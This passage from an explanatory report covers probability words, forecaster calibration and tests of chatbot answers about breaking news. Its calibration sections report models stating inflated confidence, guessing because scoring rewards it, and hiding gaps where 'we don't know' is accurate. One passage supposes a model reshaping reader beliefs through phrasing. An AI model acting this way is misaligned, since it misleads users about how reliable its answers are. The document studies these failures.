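| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The scales differ most just below the middle. An American analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 42% has to call it "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same estimate calls it a "realistic possibility". An assistant that found both reports might wrongly tell its user that the two allies disagreed.

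The American bands share their edges, so 20% can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which Defence Intelligence (2023) explains are meant to avoid a false impression of accuracy. The gaps do little harm in practice, because an analyst who rounds to the nearest five points will find a term for every figure except 50%. That omission is awkward because 50% may be the honest estimate early in a crisis.

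Meanings also change over time. An older British scale put "realistic possibility" at 25–50%, so the phrase could describe a 30% chance, which is "unlikely" on the current yardstick. An assistant that quotes an official's probability word should give the range from the scale the official was using, if it can find one.

### How readers interpret the words

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that people follow it. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, examined how readers understood sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as above 90% and "likely" as above 66%. Even with the IPCC's table in front of them, readers' best estimates of what a phrase meant fell within the official range only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia.

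The researchers then built a scale from what people already thought the words meant. In one of their methods, which goes back to work by Wallsten, Budescu and others, people rate how well each probability fits a phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely", and the ratings are plotted as a curve. The peak is the probability that fits the phrase best, and the point where the average curves for two neighbouring phrases cross becomes the boundary between them. Answers from more than 300 Americans gave ranges of 75–100% for "very likely" and 40–75% for "likely". British readers' estimates fell within the new ranges 50% of the time and Australian readers' 45%.

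That is a large improvement, but half the readers still fell outside the range. Some of the disagreement comes from the event being described, and a table of words can't remove it. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common, and also when its consequences were severe. A missile strike on a port is rare but severe, so a reader's interpretation of "likely" could shift in either direction.

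Printing a number works better than using words alone. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, as numbers or as both. People who saw a number agreed better with the official scale and distinguished low probabilities from high ones more clearly. The preprint adds that a word with a number did no better than the number alone. It's unsurprising that people who read "75%" report something close to 75%. The experiment shows that numbers convey the intended probability, but not that they help people make better decisions.

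*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, and numbers did the reverse. If the chance of a second missile is 10%, "there is a chance of another strike" suggests taking cover, while "another strike is unlikely" suggests going home. An assistant that writes only one of these has given advice, perhaps unintentionally. Writing "about 10%" leaves the decision to the user, and if the assistant means to recommend shelter, it can do so in a separate sentence.

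The same looseness is useful to anyone who wants to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments, one with academics describing research results to government policymakers, in which people used language strategically to push readers towards a conclusion. A ministry that says an enemy "may well" have fired on a hospital has committed itself to very little. An assistant should quote such a phrase exactly and not convert it into a percentage the ministry never gave.

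British analysts express uncertainty in words because numbers can look more exact than the evidence behind them. But a range such as "60–80%" would show the imprecision that "likely" only hides. The range doesn't show how much evidence supports it, so that needs a separate statement.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Suppose that people in two ports ask how likely it is that the next drone shot down overhead will drop burning debris on houses. The first port has records of 400 such interceptions, and debris hit houses in 200 of them. The second port has never had one, and the assistant starts by treating every possible rate as equally plausible. The estimate is 50% in both ports. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of interceptions before dividing, and it shows how differently the two estimates respond to new cases:

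| | First port | Second port |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptions on record | 400 | 0 |
| Estimate now | 50% | 50% |
| After the next one hits houses | 50.1% | 67% |
| After the next three all do | 50.4% | 80% |

A resident who must decide now whether to go down to the cellar should treat the two estimates alike. Someone who can wait for more information would gain almost nothing from waiting an hour in the first port, but might gain a lot in the second.

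British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the situation is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would raise their confidence. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, readers can easily misread "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a very low probability.

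Even with that rule, many analysts doubt that likelihood and confidence can be separated. Irwin and Mandel (2023) found that both intelligence analysts and non-experts treat them as related. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University describes them as "separate but not separable". According to the paper, an analyst can say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia" with moderate confidence, but it is nonsense to say that Sylvania "almost certainly" will and then claim low confidence.

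The arithmetic supports this objection. An estimate of 95% can rise by only five points. Later estimates should equal it on average, because the analyst should already have included any change they expect. The chance that new evidence will lower the estimate to 50% or less is therefore at most 10%, and an analyst who thinks such a drop is more likely than that should have given a figure below 95%. A 50% estimate can move by up to 50 points in either direction.

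Confidence ratings therefore add little at the ends of the probability scale and most in the middle, where many estimates in the first hours of a crisis belong. That is a good reason to report both probability and confidence, but one-word confidence ratings have a poor record. The university's paper describes disagreement between agencies about the criteria, confusion among the officials who read the reports, and an apparent default to "moderate". An article from the CIA recounts an earlier experiment that avoided words. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines, paired with letters for confidence in the source material. It later dropped the experiment.

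An assistant can leave out the rating and state the information the rating would have summarised, for example "this assessment rests on one ministry statement, and a photo of the depot could change it". Under the American directive, analysts should also identify developments that would alter their uncertainty, and a user can watch for those.

### How language models read and use probability words

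Language models broadly agree with people about what these words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions and compared the averages with norms from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not others.

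The newer study also suggests that negative phrasing can change the probability a reader infers. "An attack is unlikely" and "it is likely that there was no attack" should mean the same thing, but the probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, so the first sentence implies a chance of attack 15 points lower than the second. For the models, the gap is about 4 points. A model could therefore treat the two phrasings as equivalent and, by switching between them, change what its reader believes.

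Models are less dependable when they translate a number into words and back. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, which is reasonable because a handful of words can't cover every number. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15. Four smaller models were off by more than 25, which is worse than ignoring the word and answering 50 every time. If an assistant uses several models in turn, one to read sources and another to write the answer, estimates should pass between them as numbers.

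A model's prior beliefs can also distort the probability it assigns to a phrase. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belém and others in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they already treated the statement as true, an effect much stronger than in people. An assistant that reads "officials think a missile is possible" may therefore overstate the officials' estimate if its own prior for a missile is high. If it then combines that figure with its prior, it counts the prior twice.

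Agreeing on a word's meaning is also different from using the word accurately. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected GPT-4o's answers to science questions and worked out what value each of its phrases should have to match how often the answers were right:

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Value people give it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
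| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Taken literally, the last row means GPT-4o was always wrong when it said "likely", which is hard to believe. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" also share the same fitted value, probably because the method had few examples of each. The individual numbers are not very reliable, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

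The broader finding is more solid. On school mathematics problems, the researchers ranked GPT-4o's answers by how much confidence its words convey to people. This ranking scored 0.41 at separating right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Using the fitted values instead raised the score to about 0.6. A developer who lets a model write "very likely" should check how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, and the same applies to percentages.

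### What hedging does to readers

Hedging lowers trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedged answers reduced users' confidence and made them accept the AI's answer less often, but did not make their decisions more accurate. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from previous research and adds that a confident tone raises trust even when the answer is wrong.

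An example with invented figures shows how warnings can lower trust without improving accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users accept 90% of them. A warning on every answer lowers acceptance to 70%. Users then accept 56 right answers instead of 72 and 14 wrong ones instead of 18, so 80% of the answers they accept are still right. Because the warning appears on every answer, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 under Bayes' rule, meaning it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If the assistant instead warns about only 30 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and users reject those 30 and accept the other 70, then 93% of the answers they accept are right.

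Outside the laboratory, hedges seem to have less effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies. When an answer contained something checkable, users asked for support or disputed it 29% of the time. After an answer with uncertain wording, the odds that users would ask for support instead of carrying on were 1.10 times as high, and the odds that they would dispute it were 1.04 times as high. These are correlations, and the records don't show whether anyone opened a source or searched elsewhere. Users may have trusted hedged answers less without saying so, but a developer can't count on "may" or "possibly" to make people check.

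The answers also gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small manual check found that only about two-thirds of the appeals were genuine. The second may be too low, because some saved conversations had lost their links. After a correction for the false matches, appeals to authority still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

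Petridis and colleagues cite research by Steyvers and others, who found that people overestimate how accurate language models are, and that longer explanations make them more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. Experience can partly correct this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of a model's answers more than its stated confidence did. But someone asking about tonight's explosion has had no chance to observe how accurately the assistant answers questions about explosions.

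### Two versions of one answer

An assistant could answer a question about the port explosion like this:

> There are reports of an explosion at the port, possibly caused by a missile strike on a fuel depot. The situation is developing, and some of this information may be inaccurate. Official sources may have more recent updates.

Or like this:

> As of 23:40, the cause of the explosion at the port is unknown. An explosion almost certainly happened (above 95%), because people in several districts heard it. The defence ministry blames debris from a drone and calls the fire small, but a ship's captain reports three burning tanks. One resident says a missile hit the depot but doesn't claim to have seen it. It is likely (about 75%) that a drone, missile or debris started the fire. That estimate rests mainly on the ministry's statement and could change quickly. A dated picture of the depot would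 show how big the fire is, and weapon fragments would help to show the cause.

The first answer applies the same doubt to a blast that hundreds of people heard and to a missile that one resident may have guessed at, even though each sentence is defensible on its own. "Possibly" could mean almost anything to the reader. The answer gives no source for the missile claim, so the user can't discount it, and it ends by referring the user to a ministry with a stake in the story.

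The second answer attaches each doubt to a particular claim, so a user who distrusts the ministry can see that the 75% depends on it and lower the figure, and a user with a view of the harbour can see what to photograph. Because the answer starts with the time, anyone who reads it at breakfast can tell that it is probably out of date.

The second answer's weakness is that it is about three times as long as the first, which may lead readers to trust it more than they should. None of the experiments above compared two answers like these, so the case for the second rests on separate findings about numbers, hedges and sources. If space is short, the assistant should keep the time, the statement that the cause is unknown, and the names of those who disagree about the cause.

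## How well calibrated human and AI forecasters are

Comparing a few hundred of an assistant's estimates, such as "about 75%", with what happened shows whether they are reliable. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. A perfect score is zero. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

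### What the Brier score measures

Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 90% to ten claims, and seven prove true. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything. Answering 70% each time would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, the best possible with a single probability for all ten. The score's main attraction is that forecasters can get the lowest expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

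The score splits into three parts:

> Brier score = base uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Base uncertainty is the share of claims that prove true multiplied by the share that prove false, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It depends on the questions, and the forecaster can't change it. Both remaining terms group the claims by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of true claims, here (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates true claims from false ones, and is the average squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share. All ten claims got the same probability, so resolution is zero, and 0.21 − 0 + 0.04 gives 0.25 again.

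Now take 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and three forecasters:

| Stated probabilities | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% for every claim | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 claims (54 true), 40% for the other 40 (16 true) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.15 |

A forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated if 70% of those events happen. But these forecasts can't help a user decide which of two rumours to act on, because both rumours get the same number.

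Base uncertainty also makes it risky to compare scores from different sets of questions. If missiles hit a port on 2% of nights, an assistant that forecasts 2% every evening needs no skill to score about 0.02, which is far better than any expert score below.

### Experts, volunteers and intelligence analysts

In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a study of forecasts by 284 political experts. According to *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), the experts were more accurate than undergraduates but less accurate than statistical models. They were also overconfident, and experience didn't help. Even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes (resolution as a share of base uncertainty).

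Tetlock then helped to run the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of it, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others, and they tended to score higher on reasoning tests, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also revised their estimates more often, usually in small steps. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information and debated their reasons both improved accuracy. The project called its best performers superforecasters, and people now measure AI against them.

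Small updates to a forecast suit questions on which news arrives gradually, but they may be a mistake on the night of an explosion, when a single photograph can justify a large change.

Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts later coded the outcomes. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for base uncertainty, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, and 94% of them were on the correct side of 50%.

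The analysts' small miscalibration came mostly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, as one would expect of people who have to defend their work to a manager. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts expressed in words.

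Mandel and Barnes then tried correcting the forecasts. The best correction, a formula that moved estimates further from 50%, cut the typical gap between the estimates and perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A more practical version kept to the analysts' own scale, turning 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, and cut the gap to 4.6. But they fitted the formula to the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They warn other agencies against copying the correction without first studying their own record.

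*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite bias, overconfidence, which suggests that warning was wise. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and collected 63,130 judgements. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

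Friedman also sets the officials beside two groups of ordinary people, the Good Judgment volunteers and a paid online sample who took one of the same surveys:

| Stated probability | Good Judgment Project | Security officials | Paid online sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | True 75% of the time | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 85% | 62% | 55% |

The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they judged more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that the resulting errors cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

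The difference in tasks may explain part of the gap between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials, though nobody has measured how much. The analysts wrote about regions they knew, over days or weeks, and colleagues checked their drafts. The officials answered thirty or forty questions in one sitting, on assigned topics ranging from defence budgets to refugee numbers. Friedman calls the results a measure of intuition.

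### Claims about what has already happened

When someone asks what caused last night's explosion, the answer already exists, but the evidence hasn't come in. How well do the findings of these forecasting studies apply to that kind of question?

The Canadian study is the most encouraging record of professional judgement, but it provides little evidence on the kind of claim an assistant has to make about the port. About a quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the original reports were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past or ongoing event, and Mandel and Barnes, who were studying predictions, left these out. The Good Judgment volunteers also predicted future events, and could revise their forecasts as news came in.

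Friedman's survey is closer to an assistant's work in a crisis because nearly all of its questions concerned current facts and the officials answered quickly. But unlike an assistant, which can search, they weren't allowed to look anything up. They were even more overconfident on a smaller set of questions that asked for forecasts, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty. The survey shows that even experienced people can be badly overconfident when they judge facts quickly.

 

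Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the probability of whichever statement they were shown. For example, half of them estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An assistant with the same bias would give a missile a higher probability when the user asks "was it a missile?" than when the user asks what happened. Estimating all the possible causes together, so that their probabilities add up to 100%, guards against this.

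Officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better). About nine-tenths of the improvement came from better calibration, because they expressed less certainty. Even so, their average score was still worse than that of someone who always says 50%.

### AI forecasters and superforecasters

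By late 2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series on topics like share prices and armed conflict.

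| ForecastBench results | Best AI score | Superforecasters' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| Later update, led by GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Early 2026, with Grok 4.20 | 0.102 | 0.017 |
| July 2026 | Not comparable | Too small to distinguish from zero |

*Foresight Arena* (2026) collects the 2024 figures, and the next two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* and *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The questions and scoring adjustments changed over time, so the human lead over AI is a better guide to progress than the raw scores. The early 2026 update projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

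The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, and combines forecasts from several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median.

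Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute uses statistics to extend the comparison with AI to today's questions, but admits that this method grows less reliable with time. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of them. An assistant asked what caused a fuel depot explosion an hour ago would have no market price to copy.

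Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid the frozen baseline, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season, where zero means a draw and a negative number means the professionals won:

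| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are well within the range of chance. In the summer, professionals still took the top four places when everyone competed alone. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 together scored −12.08, presumably because the weak bots lowered the team's score.

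These results come mostly from specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them, and says researchers still need to learn how well the success carries over to less traditional questions.

### Conflict questions and short horizons

Overall forecasting results may not show how well calibrated an AI is about breaking news. ForecastBench includes questions built from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but the July announcement combines them with questions on economics, finance and Wikipedia. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus contest of about fifty questions, including whether the United States would attack Iran. An AI came third, which is a strong result, but the contest had too few war questions to show whether a system is calibrated about war.

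The forecasting horizons are also too long for a fast-moving crisis. ForecastBench needs around ten days before enough of its data questions resolve for even a preliminary ranking, and the Metaculus questions ran for weeks or months. None of these contests includes questions about the cause of an event that happened two hours ago.

Forecasting may also take different skills from working out what has just happened in a crisis. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for predicting the next month, but after an explosion the status quo has already changed, and the assistant has to work out which unusual thing happened.

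### Confidence in answers from retrieved documents

When an ordinary model searches for an answer and then states its confidence, it is much less well calibrated than you would expect from the forecasting scores. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.40.

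In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models that answered from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Every model's average error was above 0.4. When the researchers added two contradictory passages to a correct one, two of the models made more mistakes but stayed about as confident. Adding irrelevant passages raised their confidence. This is a serious problem in a crisis, when searches return both kinds of passage.

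Larger models do better, but search still makes their stated confidence less reliable. The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of four commercial models on 783 questions about older facts. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73% to 87%, but it also raised calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Sonnet.

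The kind of tool seems to matter. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, looked at questions that a small Qwen model got wrong with or without tools, and recorded its average confidence in those wrong answers:

| Questions and tool | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ), web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA), web search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
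| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Running code can expose a mistake, since a program may crash or print an absurd number, but a search almost always returns something that looks relevant, even when it doesn't answer the question.

Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web-browsing agents on very hard search questions. The best agent was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90–94% confidence, but answers given with less than 70% confidence were almost never right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' confidence helps to sort answers but shouldn't be treated as a probability until a developer has recalibrated it against known results. An assistant could reasonably use such a score to decide which claim to check next, but it shouldn't show the score to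 the user as "93%".

### Whether calibration training carries over

Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples that showed how to judge each passage before stating confidence. This reduced calibration error by 10.9% on the kinds of questions used in training and by 8.0% on other kinds.

However, one of their rules would fail in a crisis, because it tells the model to fall back on what it learned in training when passages contradict each other. The rule makes sense for a novelist's birthplace, but for last night's explosion, the model would be left with a guess it could have made before the event.

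Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each answer, and tried basing the reward on the Brier score. The simplest version had a weakness because it gave correct and wrong answers the same reward when the model's stated confidence was zero. Their alternative always gives a correct answer a higher reward than a wrong one. It cut calibration error by up to 68% compared with earlier methods while keeping accuracy competitive, and the gains held on a new set of factual questions and on live web search.

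The paper's reward has one weight for confidence in right answers and another for confidence in wrong ones. If the weights are equal, a model scores highest by stating its actual chance of being right. If the penalty for wrong answers is twice as heavy, a model that is right 70% of the time scores highest by stating about 54% confidence. A developer might want that caution, but the stated confidence would no longer match how often the model is right.

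So calibration can transfer from one set of factual questions to another. But these were small models, and each question had a settled answer already on record. It is still unclear whether the training would help with a contested missile strike.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes part of models' overconfidence to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

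Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the second model higher, 64 to 60, and doesn't show its 36 wrong answers. If the scoring also deducted three points for each wrong answer, the first model would still score 60 and the second would score −44. Under that rule, a guess raises the expected score only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

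Developers could match the penalty for a wrong answer to the harm it would do. Naming the wrong person as an attacker might lose a model 19 points, so that it would gain from giving a name only when it was more than 95% confident. Kalai and colleagues want such changes made to the main benchmarks, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

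"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that some errors start earlier, when a model first learns from text. It predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will invent at least a fifth of birthdays. Facts without a pattern are hard to learn from one example, and the training data contains no examples of an event from this morning.

The arithmetic about guessing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from test scores, or whether new scoring would change what companies build. The training results from Xuan and colleagues are encouraging on the second question, because models rewarded for accurately reporting their confidence became better calibrated.

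### Why calibration in a crisis is hard to measure

A developer checking an assistant's record on breaking news would soon run short of cases. Suppose the assistant gave 80% to each of 20 claims and 14 proved true. This would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated assistant would do that badly or worse about one time in five. *Foresight Arena* states that even 50 rounds of its forecasting contest give only marginal statistical power to tell forecasters apart.

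Claims about the same event are also linked. Whether a missile hit the depot, who fired it, how many tanks burned and whether the ministry lied may all depend on the same few facts. If 20 claims about one explosion have an average correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information about the assistant's accuracy as three unrelated claims. Asking 10 questions about each of 30 events would therefore test the assistant far better than asking 300 questions about one event.

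Scoring a forecast also requires someone to decide what happened. Even in the Canadian study, about 20% of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and including them with partial scores raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. Outcomes are harder to establish in a crisis, as the argument over Al-Ahli hospital shows. If an assistant gives 100 claims a 90% probability each, and investigators settle 80 of them and find 72 true, the assistant looks perfectly calibrated. But the share of all 100 claims that are true could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on the other 20, which are probably the hardest ones.

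Replaying old crises would supply more cases, but the model's training data may include the outcome, and a search may return articles written later. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025) report based its claim to match superforecasters partly on questions that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, notes that later information had leaked into 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results, and that a separate live test on 64 markets was too small to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. A fair replay would need a model trained before the event and an archive of what people could read at the time, including posts since deleted.

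## Tests of AI answers about breaking news

Testing chatbots on fresh news avoids one problem with replaying old crises, which is that the model's training data may already include the outcome. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and university researchers have run these tests since late 2024, and their main results seem to conflict. In one test, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers, while in another the best chatbots answered about 95% of questions correctly.

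### Broadcasters as graders

The BBC ran the first large test in December 2024. It opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asked them about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then reviewed the answers (Owen, 2025). Nine in ten of the 362 answers had at least one issue, and 51% had a significant one. The share with significant issues ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

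EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) extended the method to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the same four assistants a shared set of 30 questions, chosen from ones their audiences had asked. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and whether they separated opinion from fact.

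| Share of answers with a significant issue | All | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 45% | 30% | 36% | 37% | 76% |
| With sourcing | 31% | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |

Gemini's sourcing accounts for much of the 45% figure, which falls to about 34% without Gemini. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. So it is a misreading to say that 45% of answers were factually wrong, though a serious factual problem in one answer in five is still bad.

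Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Few ordinary users would add this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing problems. For example, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. The graders also had an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with broadcasters for readers, and the report urges regulators to consider intervening. But anyone can easily confirm many of the errors. For example, Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing an article from 2006.

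The most useful result for crises is which questions assistants most often got wrong. 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened about two months before the test, but articles with earlier tolls were still online, and Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often merged articles from different dates. The assistants also rarely admitted ignorance. They refused only 0.5% of questions, and one BBC evaluator complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

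Nobody seems to have repeated the European study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026. The best evidence of a trend comes from the BBC's share of the two rounds, in which answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% and those with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement.

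### Same-day news as a quiz

Suzgun and colleagues asked much narrower questions. For 14 days in February 2026, their program collected the top stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A language model turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a date, a place or a quoted figure, and six chatbots answered them with web search on. On four of the days, the researchers also put a false detail into some of the English questions and tested four of the chatbots on these.

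| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, altered questions | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The ordinary scores are impressive, but the chatbots were helped by answer options, which someone asking what exploded at the port couldn't supply. On one day in April the researchers asked the same questions with and without options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o mini lost 22. Lucky guesses can't explain most of the drop. If chatbots that didn't know an answer had picked one of the five options at random, removing the options would have lowered the score only to about 84%.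 The options probably also showed the chatbots what kind of detail to look for.

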